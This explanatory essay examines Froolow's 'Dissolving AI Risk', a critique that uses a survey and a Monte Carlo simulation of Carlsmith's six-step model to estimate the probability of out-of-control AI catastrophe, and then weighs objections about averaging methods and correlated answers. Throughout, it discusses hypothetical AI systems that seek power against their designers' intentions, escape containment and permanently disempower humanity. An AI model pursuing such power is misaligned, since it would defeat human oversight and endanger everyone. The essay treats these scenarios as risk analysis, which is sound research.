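# Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk": parameter uncertainty and the probability of AI catastrophe

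## The essay, the risk model and the survey

A health economist writing as Froolow published the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. The essay concerns out-of-control AI catastrophe, in which an AI permanently disempowers humanity without anyone having directed it to. Forecasters often estimate the probability of such an event by splitting the path to it into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. Froolow argued that people who do this overlook how unsure they are about each number, and that when the whole calculation includes that uncertainty, most of the worlds we might be living in turn out to have low risk. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, roughly a tenth of the figure Froolow set out to challenge.

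### A tool from health economics

"Dissolving AI Risk" grew out of a complaint Froolow made in *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022) that effective altruists readily admit they might be wrong but seldom measure how wrong, or ask whether the error would change a decision. The essay distinguishes parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which steps the model should have and how they connect.

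Health economists have a standard tool for parameter uncertainty, called probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Suppose a programme spends $10 per treatment and each treatment saves a tenth of a year of life. A year of life then costs $100, so the programme is better value than a rival that reliably saves one for $120. But the treatment might cost anywhere from $8 to $12 and save anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 of a year. A computer draws a value for each input from its range and recalculates the cost per year of life. A draw of $11 and 0.06 gives $183, which is worse than the rival, while a draw of $9 and 0.14 gives $64, which is better. After several hundred draws, the analyst has a spread of results and can see how often the programme would be the wrong choice.

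Froolow did this 500 times with a rebuilt version of the spreadsheet that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare its recommended charities. Sightsavers, which ranked first on best-guess inputs, came first in only about a third of the runs, and HKI came first in another third. Froolow said the input ranges were guesswork, so the shares illustrate the technique and should not guide a donor. Froolow also warned against using such shares to divide up donations. A charity that comes first in a third of the runs may do badly or even cause harm in the others, so averages still matter. The same warning is relevant when the technique is applied to AI.

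Not all charity evaluators want more formal uncertainty analysis. GiveWell writes in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it expects its best-guess estimates to remain the most important perspective in its decisions, and that it prefers to work on getting well-considered inputs into the model. The judges of the criticism contest Froolow had entered liked the essay, but thought it had not shown why formal uncertainty analysis matters in fields where precise measurement plays a smaller part. Froolow responded by applying the analysis to AI risk.

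### The Future Fund's question

Froolow wrote "Dissolving AI Risk" for a second contest. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, put the relevant question as a conditional probability: if somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, how likely is it that humanity will go extinct, or lose most of its future potential, because it loses control of that AGI? He counted as AGI any AI that would transform the world as profoundly as programs able to do every human job for $25 an hour or less.

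Beckstead's own answer was 15%. An analysis that moved it down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The percentages were betting odds, at which Beckstead would have been about equally willing to bet on either side. If Froolow's 1.6% had persuaded him, it would have moved him below the 3% threshold. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023), another funder, then held a smaller contest that it called the "spiritual successor" to this one, in which Froolow's essay won a prize.

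### Carlsmith's six steps

Froolow needed a model to add the uncertainty to, and searched the archives of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site, for any that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability. This excluded well-known works by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, which give no probabilities. The search found one model and ten reviews of it. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the model in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and the reviewers kept its structure but supplied their own numbers. The model was also a sensible choice for this audience, since Beckstead had called Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, if perhaps somewhat low in total, and had said he would probably change his view if someone showed that they should be much higher or lower.

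The Carlsmith model asks whether six things will all happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (science, hacking, strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans: 65%.
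2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions once in use than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in this way and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth: 65%.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
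6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six steps, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% (Froolow gives it as approximately 10%) without publishing new figures for the steps. He also considered uncertainty, and found that the total ran from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for the steps. He had also tried sampling the inputs from distributions, which he said narrowed the range a little but missed some of the correlations between steps.

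To fit the contest, Froolow removed the first step of Carlsmith's model, because the Future Fund asked about the risk given that someone builds AGI. That change alone raises Carlsmith's original figure from 5.1% to 7.9%, so part of the gap between his estimate and Beckstead's came from answering different questions. Froolow also removed the 2070 deadline for the catastrophe, because the Future Fund set a deadline for AGI but not for the disaster that might follow.

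The third change was a new step: nobody deliberately gives the AI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. Froolow added it because Froolow thought the Carlsmith model lumps together an AI that escapes control and an AI that somebody misuses, which call for quite different spending by a funder. This misreads Carlsmith, who says in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the estimate leaves out cases in which AI "empower[s] human actors in the wrong ways", and whose third and fourth steps concern only power that the designers did not intend the system to seek. The new step does rule out some misuse that Froolow's fourth step would otherwise include, because Froolow worded that step more loosely than Carlsmith did. It is about whether the AI will meet inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage, and no longer mentions unintended power-seeking. But with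 the new step, the model counts every world with this kind of deliberate misuse as a world without an out-of-control AI catastrophe, although one AI in the hands of a malicious group would do nothing to keep another under control.

### The survey

Carlsmith and his reviewers had answered a different question, so Froolow collected new numbers. A questionnaire went out to readers of the EA Forum, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, a blog with much the same audience, and 42 people filled it in. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, fully or marginally. (Froolow had meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, where more of the specialists write, and left it out by mistake.)

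Respondents gave a single number for each step and could not say how sure they were of it. Some objected that no single number could express their view, for instance that a step was either very likely or very unlikely. Froolow deliberately left out any measure of individual uncertainty, intending to build the distributions by pooling different people's answers. The rest of the essay therefore treats disagreement between respondents as uncertainty, and the data do not record how much each respondent doubted their own answers.

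Froolow cleaned the survey data only lightly. About a third of the respondents typed "50%" where the form required "50", and a check question at the end caught these errors. Froolow also changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, because he averaged the answers to each step using the geometric mean of odds. This method converts probabilities to odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. It can't use 0% or 100%, whose log odds are infinite. Froolow pointed out that, as a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% is treated as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

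These were the averages, with each step again conditional on those above it:

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
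| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The survey respondents' average estimates for the five steps they share with Carlsmith multiply to about 30%, nearly four times his 7.9%, though his estimates had a cutoff date and theirs did not. The new step on misuse brings the total down to 18.7%, close to the Future Fund's 15%.

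Froolow took the rough match between the last two rows as a sign that the respondents were consistent. That is fair for the whole group, but the experts' two figures differ by almost ten points, and the direct answer is higher in both columns. Carlsmith had named two possible causes of such a gap. People hesitate to give any one step a very high probability, so each added step tends to lower the product, and a catastrophe can also happen without every step on the list coming true.

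The experts differ from the rest mainly over containment, meaning whether humanity could still stop a misaligned AI that had gained some power. Non-experts thought failure about as likely as success, while experts put the chance of failure at three in four. Froolow wrote that this disagreement appears to drive almost all of the difference between the two totals, but that overstates its effect. Replacing only the general containment figure with the experts' figure raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%. Much of the remainder comes from the step on misuse, which experts thought less likely.

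Froolow used all 42 respondents in the main analysis because "expert" had no objective definition here and because the full group came closer to the Future Fund's own estimate. The second reason is weak, since the essay is meant to test that estimate, but Froolow reports choosing the full group before seeing the results.

Froolow was candid about the survey's other faults:

- It did not tell respondents to assume that no other disaster destroys humanity first. Some assumed it and some did not, which Froolow thought made the answers slightly too high on average.
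- "Alignment" meant different things to different people.
- Ten respondents expected AGI in 2070 or later, although the contest asked about AGI developed by 2070. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others', so Froolow kept them.

None of these looks large enough to matter much beside the choice of whom to ask.

### Whose opinions these are

A reader pressed that last point in the comments under the essay, arguing that the result depends more on who supplies the estimates than on how they are analysed. The reader said that estimates from the general public would probably be lower and those from people who work on AI risk would be higher, citing a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk. All 44 respondents gave a probability above 1.6%, with a lowest answer of 1.9%. The typical answer was between 20% and 40%, depending on the question and the kind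 of average.

Froolow agreed that the sample makes a big difference to the headline figure, but expected readers of these sites to overstate the risk if anything, and noted that almost all of the survey's own respondents had also put the overall risk above 1.6%. The reply succeeds on this point. The two groups broadly agree, with Froolow's direct average of 23.2% inside Bensinger's range, so the low result must come from the calculation rather than from unusually calm respondents. Froolow also said that the mechanism was the point of the essay and would appear in any set of answers that varied widely enough.

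The rest of the objection stands, because no analysis can make the survey answers better informed than the people who gave them. Froolow conceded that the headline result strictly describes what a community interested in AI believes, which is a guide to the actual risk only if that community's judgement is good. The result also reflects beliefs held in 2022, and Carlsmith's own estimate had at least doubled in the thirteen months before May of that year.

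## How random sampling produces mostly low-risk worlds

The averages from Froolow's survey multiply to 18.7%, but the headline estimate in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is 1.6%. The difference comes from how Froolow combined the answers and then averaged the results. Froolow borrowed the method for combining them from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper about whether intelligent alien life exists.

### One answer per step, 5,000 times

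The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that our galaxy holds many civilisations and the fact that we have found no sign of any. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attributed this expectation to the way people use the Drake equation. The equation is the usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations, and it multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears. People mostly enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew all seven exactly.

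"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied together to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is practically zero. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations across all runs is still 100.

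Sandberg and colleagues collected published guesses for each factor in the real equation, then repeatedly picked one guess per factor at random and multiplied them together. Each result is a synthetic estimate, which combines different people's guesses and may not match anyone's own forecast. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the estimates were below one.

Froolow did the same with the survey. The computer drew one respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together to produce a synthetic estimate. It did this 5,000 times. Froolow treated each synthetic estimate as the level of risk in a simulated world, meaning a world we might live in.

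Low answers affect the result of this procedure much more than high ones do. If all six draws are 60%, a typical answer to the question about containment, the product is about 5%. If the fifth draw is 10% instead, the product is down to 1.3% after five draws, and even a sixth draw of 100% leaves it there. High draws don't cancel out low ones, although people tend to expect them to. Compared with a typical draw of 60%, the highest possible draw raises the product by two thirds, while a draw of 10% divides it by six and a draw of 1% divides it by sixty.

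A few low answers are enough to produce this effect. By Froolow's count, ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%. They gave 19 such answers in total, about one in thirteen of all answers. Each synthetic estimate combines six random draws, so more than a third of the estimates will contain at least one answer below 10%.

### The simulated worlds

About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. According to readers who quoted the chart in the comments, a third of the worlds were below 1%, 13% were between 3% and 7%, and 7.6% were above 35%. Froolow presented this distribution optimistically but also gave the pessimistic reading that if we ever learn we don't live in a low-risk world, the risk is much higher than we had thought.

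Froolow most wanted readers to conclude that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3%. A majority of 51% is weak support for that claim. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much their 30% estimate depended on a few unusual guesses and reported an interval from 27% to 52%. Froolow gave no interval for the 51%, and with only 42 respondents, it would probably have extended well below half.

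### Does the result survive other inputs?

Froolow reran the simulation on two other sets of numbers. One came from the 14 self-described experts. Froolow improvised the other by multiplying the odds in Carlsmith's and his reviewers' estimates by 1.5 and treating the arrival of AGI as certain, which brought the total up to the Future Fund's figure. Froolow admitted that this had no methodological justification. In both cases, only 35–40% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%. That is still a lot of low-risk worlds, but they are not "more probable than not" on either set of numbers.

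Froolow also ran the method on the unadjusted estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers and again found many more low-risk worlds than high-risk ones, so the skew isn't peculiar to the survey. Froolow then varied each of Carlsmith's original figures by at most 1%. The result was almost exactly Carlsmith's own total, as expected, because the skew depends on inputs that differ widely. This is a good test of the spreadsheet, but it doesn't show whether the spread of answers in a survey is the right spread to put in.

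The third check shortened the model to four steps, in case the original six counted some steps twice. Froolow merged disempowerment with existential catastrophe, and deployment with exposure to dangerous inputs. Very low-risk worlds became somewhat rarer, and the headline average hardly changed. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Froolow merged the steps by multiplying each person's two answers together, which kept all the low answers in the model.

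One commenter worried that sampling magnifies the influence of unusual respondents, some of whom may have answered in a hurry or disliked the breakdown into steps. If one person in 42 gives very low answers to every question, that person accounts for about 2% of the individual forecasts but contributes at least one answer to about 13% of the synthetic ones. The commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, so Froolow dropped the top and bottom 10% for each step. The geometric mean of odds, the average used for the headline figure of 1.6%, rose to about 7%.

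Froolow called this an important limitation that the essay had totally overlooked. After the trimming, only the containment question still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, so the mechanism no longer really applied. Whether trimming is right depends on who gave the extreme answers. A respondent who puts the chance that alignment is hard at 2% may have thought about it more carefully than anyone else in the sample. But the headline figure depends on a small number of such answers, and nobody has checked whether they were carefully considered.

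### Does catastrophe need every step?

All of these checks keep the Carlsmith model's conjunctive design, in which catastrophe happens only if every step in the list happens. Another commenter multiplied together six random numbers between 10% and 90% that had nothing to do with AI. After repeating this thousands of times, the commenter noted that models of this kind tend to give results below 5%.

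Several readers therefore objected to the design itself. One argued that a long conjunctive model already pushes estimates down, and that surveying many people makes this worse. A single careful forecaster can guard against this, but in a crowd some people will hesitate to give high probabilities, as Carlsmith had noted, and others will forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The same reader expected much higher figures from a disjunctive model, in which any one of several routes is enough for catastrophe, but thought they would be just as untrustworthy. The reader proposed building several models, weighting them by plausibility and averaging the results.

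Multiplying the probabilities of the steps covers only catastrophes that pass through all of them, so the probability of catastrophes that skip a step has to be added separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe from those that don't, such as a permanent loss of human agency through gradual institutional change. Carlsmith made a small allowance for cases his steps miss, but Froolow's model does not.

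How much is missing depends on whether the steps are necessary, and another reader went through them one at a time. The reader argued that strong incentives to build advanced AI are not necessary, because people will build it anyway out of curiosity or for a research grant, much as some scientists do risky work on viruses for little reward. The reader also argued that alignment does not have to be hard, since in a big world somebody will try a bad design even when a good one is available. The reader accepted the later steps on damage, takeover and the loss of humanity's future, but thought that avoiding them would take several pieces of good luck at once.

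Given the survey's numbers, the first of these points matters little, because respondents gave the incentives an average probability of 97.2%. The second matters more. Removing both steps raises the product of the averages from 18.7% to about 26% and takes away one of the simulation's main sources of low draws.

The first of Froolow's two replies was that nobody had published a disjunctive model with probabilities, and that people who believed in one should publish it instead of calling the existing model biased. This is a fair challenge, but the lack of a published alternative doesn't make the existing model right. Froolow had also searched only a few forums, and Barrett and Baum (2016) had already set out a structural model in an academic journal, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

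The second reply was that a good model multiplies where it should and adds where it should, and that the skew will appear wherever some of the steps have to be multiplied. This is true of each individual route to catastrophe, but when there are several routes, the total risk is low only if the risk from every route is low. Suppose there were three independent routes like Froolow's, each with a risk below 3% in 51% of worlds. Only about 13% of worlds would then be below 3% on all three. Froolow recognised a version of this problem in the essay, noting that the model has only one AGI and "greatly misspecifies the AGI landscape" if containing the first doesn't mean containing the next.

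### Froolow's sequel

Froolow promised a second essay on structural uncertainty and entered it in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. That essay examined a different assumption, about timing. The Carlsmith model estimates the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, but another disaster may destroy humanity first, or researchers may first solve alignment so completely that the danger disappears.

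The survey had asked for dates as well as probabilities. The median respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, which would be slightly too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. Froolow drew dates at random from the answers and counted how often each event came first. The probability of each step stayed fixed at its arithmetic mean, so that only the change in structure could affect the result. The risk of out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

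This shows that structure can matter as much as the numbers, which was the sequel's point. It is weak evidence that the true risk is lower, because Froolow had added only things that can stop an AI catastrophe and no new ways for one to happen, so the estimate could hardly have gone up. Froolow also noted that much of the lost probability had moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, and that defining success as a complete solution to alignment may have been over-zealous. By then Froolow was also more sympathetic to the disjunctive side, and praised an essay by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for arguing that the Carlsmith model will underestimate the risk if there are many routes to disaster.

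### Later models

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) rebuilt the Carlsmith model as an interactive program and reproduced Froolow's effect. They started with Carlsmith's figures, and as they steadily increased the uncertainty in each one, the median result dropped from 5% to about 0.75%. They then asked why being less certain of our beliefs should make the world safer.

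Martin and colleagues answer that it shouldn't, and they show this by reversing the model so that humanity survives only if six things all go right. If people typically give each a 95% chance, the risk of catastrophe is about 26%. If one of the six draws is 10% instead, the risk rises to 92%. In this version low draws produce dangerous worlds, and more uncertainty makes the typical world look worse. In both versions, more uncertainty doesn't change the arithmetic mean of the draws, as long as the answers to different steps are independent, and they hold that this mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is. The Fermi paradox is different because the question there is how often the number of civilisations falls below one, and sampling does change the answer to that.

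They did not claim to know whether the model should be conjunctive or disjunctive. They suggested running both versions side by side, or reducing Carlsmith's chain to three questions: when AGI arrives, whether alignment is hard, and whether a misaligned AGI would take over. At the time, they had built only the Carlsmith version.

Their work was part of MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk), a project to turn arguments about AI into explicit models. In the first essay Froolow had expected MTAIR to settle the structural question completely. In the sequel Froolow believed that the project had ended when FTX collapsed. That was premature, but the comparison of rival structures had still not appeared. One reason may be the labour involved. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating this kind of work, estimates that formalising a single argument takes 200 to 400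 hours of expert time. It adds that the finished models went out of date quickly and could each represent only one worldview. The thesis proposes a successor, AMTAIR, in which language models extract the structure and probabilities from written arguments.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also uses a conjunctive model of catastrophe. It lists four ways humanity might survive: science stalls before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or we reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. Small disagreements about each safeguard therefore compound into large disagreements about the total risk. Someone who gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, arrives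 at a 66% risk of destruction. At 50% per safeguard the risk is 6.25%, and at 90% it is 0.01%.

Applying Froolow's method to these three forecasters means drawing one of their answers for each safeguard. This gives 81 possible combinations, and 49 of them have a risk below 3%. So 60% of the simulated worlds are low-risk, although two of the three forecasters put the risk above 6%.

Cappelen and colleagues concluded that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replied that a person with no reason to favour one outcome over another should assign destruction a higher probability than the model at first seems to give, because of how the layers relate to each other. The result depends on what the person is indifferent about. Tossing a fair coin at each layer gives 6.25%, while treating the five possible endings (four kinds of survival, and destruction)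 as equally likely gives 20%. Grossi also argued that any such estimate suffers from doubt about the options and about which states of the world are possible. Sampling more numbers does not reduce that kind of doubt.

Ten years before they co-wrote the Fermi paper, Ord and Sandberg gave a more general warning with Hillerbrand. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that a very low figure is suspect when the argument is much more likely than that to contain a mistake. Suppose someone is 80% confident in Froolow's chain and its 1.6% estimate, and thinks the risk is 10% if the chain is wrong. Their overall estimate should be about 3.3%, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

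## Why the same answers give 1.6%, 9.7% or 17%

Froolow's 1.6% is one kind of average of 5,000 simulated risks, while their ordinary average is 9.65%. Keeping each respondent's six answers together, instead of mixing them with other people's, raises the ordinary average to 17.3%. The contest's thresholds were 7% and 3%, so whether the essay qualified depends on which figure is right.

### Two averages

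The arithmetic mean of n probabilities is their sum divided by n:

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds, which Froolow also used to average the survey answers, works with odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

G = O / (1 + O)

Very small probabilities pull down the geometric mean of odds much more than the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the lower number drops to 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. This matters a great deal for Froolow's simulation, because several low draws in a row can produce a risk of around one in a million.

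### If the worlds are possibilities

If each simulated risk is the chance of catastrophe in a world we might live in, we can find the total probability of catastrophe using probability theory. We multiply the chance that we live in each world by the chance of catastrophe there, then add the results. Because the 5,000 worlds are equally likely, this sum is the arithmetic mean, 9.65%.

One reader used a single bar of Froolow's chart to show that 1.6% can't be right under this interpretation. There is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world with a risk above 35%, so the total risk is at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%, even if every other world is perfectly safe. If every world instead has the lowest risk that its place in the chart allows (zero for those below 3%), the total is nearly 6%.

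Froolow distrusted the mean because of the Fermi paradox, and quoted an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose God flips a coin and makes either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but it shouldn't surprise us to find none. The same reader replied that the coin might instead decide whether our risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. Our chance of extinction is then 18%, which is the mean. Averaging probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, gives the probability of the event, even though an average number of civilisations may be a number that never occurs.

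An employee of the FTX Foundation, who had no part in judging the contest, made the argument with a bet. You flip a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. You win $80 if both land heads and otherwise lose $20. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. If those are equally likely, your overall chance is 25%, and the bet is worth $5 to you on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a probability of about 9%. (The employee gave it as 9.85%, but that is the averaged odds, not the probability.) At 9% you would expect to lose about $11, so you would refuse the bet. Yet someone who played 100 times, with a new second coin each time, could expect to win 25 times and come out $500 ahead.

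The contest's probabilities were betting odds, so this argument applies to them directly. Froolow suggested in a footnote that the geometric mean might suit a different kind of bet, where the payment depends on the forecast's accuracy. A reader objected that the arithmetic mean is still the best forecast in such a bet, and Froolow withdrew the footnote.

### If the answers are forecasts

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the task is to combine several forecasters' opinions. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has written several guides to this problem, gave an empirical and a theoretical reason for using it in *Aggregating forecasts*, and recommended it as the default in September 2021.

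The empirical reason came from Satopää and colleagues, who had compared ways of combining the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. A reader of Sevilla's guide then tried the methods on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, slightly better than the arithmetic mean's 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more, improving the geometric mean's score from 0.130 to 0.116.

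The theoretical reason for using the geometric mean of odds is how it handles new evidence. Suppose all the forecasters agree that a piece of news doubles the odds of an event. If each of them doubles their own odds, the geometric mean doubles too, so the group gets the same result whether it combines its forecasts before or after the news. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters. Forecasts of 10% and 50% average 30%, which the news would raise to about 46%, but if the two people update first, their average is about 42%.

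*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean instead. Its example is someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. A critic of Sevilla's guide added that news should also change how much we trust each forecaster, since some will have expected it more than others. The critic also said that the geometric mean of odds may have done better in tests only because the forecasters were too cautious. Combining odds tends to give more extreme answers, which helps correct for that caution. Sevilla checked this by pushing both averages towards the extremes by whatever amount suited each best. They then tied on the Brier score, but the geometric mean of odds stayed ahead on a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. He admitted that choosing the amounts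 in hindsight made this suggestive at best.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, thought Sevilla's advice too general. Suppose you can have a prize worth 10 for certain, or a gamble on a prize worth 500, which one expert gives a 10% chance of paying out and another gives 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but only about 5 if you use the geometric mean of odds, so with the geometric mean you would turn it down. If the second expert's estimate fell to one in a billion, the same method would lead you to turn down the gamble even for a prize of 500,000. Ord found this crazy, because one of your two experts still puts the chance of winning at 10%.

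Ord did not conclude that the arithmetic mean is always right. In another of his examples, A, B and C each receive one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each tells you privately that C has a 50% chance of winning. Their answers mean that neither holds the king, so C must have it and is certain to win. Any average of 50% and 50% is still 50%. How to combine forecasts depends on what each forecaster knows and how their information overlaps.

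Sevilla still preferred the geometric mean of odds for people's considered forecasts, but he came to recommend the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another, since at most one of them can be right. Linch, a commenter on Froolow's essay, thought the geometric mean was a reasonable default because the survey was closer to a set of forecasts than to a set of known chances. But Linch also thought Froolow was far too confident in that method.

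Froolow agreed that whether the essay should move the Future Fund's estimate depended on the choice of average, and conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer either one for this purpose. Froolow still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and said the spread of risks was the real point.

This concession doesn't go far enough. If the 5,000 simulated risks are worlds we might live in, we have to average them with the arithmetic mean. If we are instead combining forecasts, we should combine those of the 42 respondents, because almost none of the 5,000 mixtures is anyone's considered view. Sevilla's evidence comes from real forecasters, so it doesn't support using his average on random mixtures of people's answers.

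### Averaging before or after multiplying

As in Martin and colleagues' version of the model, the simulation could not have lowered the arithmetic mean, because when a computer draws the answer to each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from chance variation. If a chain has two steps, and for each step half the respondents answer 10% and half answer 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 25%. Averaging the answers first gives 50% for each step, and 50% × 50% is also 25%.

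A reader pointed this out and asked Froolow to check it against the survey. Froolow took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each step, multiplied the six means and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. Froolow attributed the difference to missing answers, but 5,000 random draws could easily produce a gap that size by chance.

Yet the essay presents a fall from 18.7% without parameter uncertainty to 1.6% with it. The two figures come from averaging at different stages. For the 18.7%, Froolow averaged the answers to each step, using the geometric mean of odds, and then multiplied the six averages. For the 1.6%, Froolow multiplied first and then took the geometric mean of odds of the products. In the two-step example, the same answers give 25% if averaged first and 12.5% if multiplied first. When a commenter asked about the discrepancy, Froolow acknowledged changing method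 partway through and called it "a tiny bit naughty", but argued that other people's models implicitly average first and that the essay was meant to show what a difference this makes.

The geometric mean of odds exaggerates the fall because it gives a higher average than the arithmetic mean when most answers are high, and a lower one when most are low. For answers of 60% and 99%, it gives 92% instead of 79.5%, and for answers of 1% and 40%, it gives 8% instead of 20.5%. Most of the survey's answers to individual steps were high and most of the products were low, so this average raised the starting figure and lowered the final one. With arithmetic means throughout, the essay's starting figure would have been 9.74% and its final figure 9.65%.

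The reader who had calculated the 2.66% minimum told Froolow that either most respondents' answers to the individual steps were too high or the risk was well above 1.6%. Froolow chose the first, saying that the respondents had given single numbers when they were uncertain about them. But a single probability can already include that uncertainty. Somebody who thinks a step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening should answer 50%, and lowering that answer afterwards because the person was unsure would be a mistake.

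### Mixing different people's answers

The 17.3% figure comes from multiplying each respondent's six answers together and taking the arithmetic mean of the results. The simulation gives 9.65% instead because it assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others.

The Carlsmith model's probabilities are conditional, so it doesn't require the steps themselves to be unrelated. The problem arises when the computer multiplies one person's answer about alignment by another person's answer about containment. Someone who expects AI to be more powerful than most people do may give high answers to both questions for that reason, and random mixing separates those answers.

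A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps, so her total risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% for each, so his is about 94%. If we trust them equally and keep each forecaster's answers together, the arithmetic mean of their total risks is 47%. If we instead mix their answers, taking each step's from either forecaster, there are 64 possible combinations, and only the one made up entirely of Bjorn's answers has a risk above 10%. The mean then drops to 2.6%.

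The same four calculations are possible for the survey, and Froolow supplied the figures in reply to readers:

| How the answers are combined | Aida and Bjorn | Froolow's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by person, arithmetic mean | 47% | 17.3% |
| Kept by person, geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Mixed across people, arithmetic mean | 2.6% | 9.65% |
| Mixed across people, geometric mean of odds | 0.1% | 1.6% |

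Whether to mix depends on why people disagree. If Aida and Bjorn disagree about six unrelated matters, each may be right about some of them, and mixing makes sense. If they disagree because one of them has a mistaken picture of the world, that person is probably wrong about most of the steps. In that case, if we learn that Bjorn was wrong about the first step, we should trust his other answers less, but the simulation would keep drawing them just as often. The commenter thought disagreements among alignment researchers were often of this second kind.

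Froolow called this unquestionably the strongest argument against the method as applied to AI risk. Froolow had already warned in the essay that the method was "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated, and gave the example of AI that copies a human brain, which might be the quickest way to AGI and also make alignment easy.

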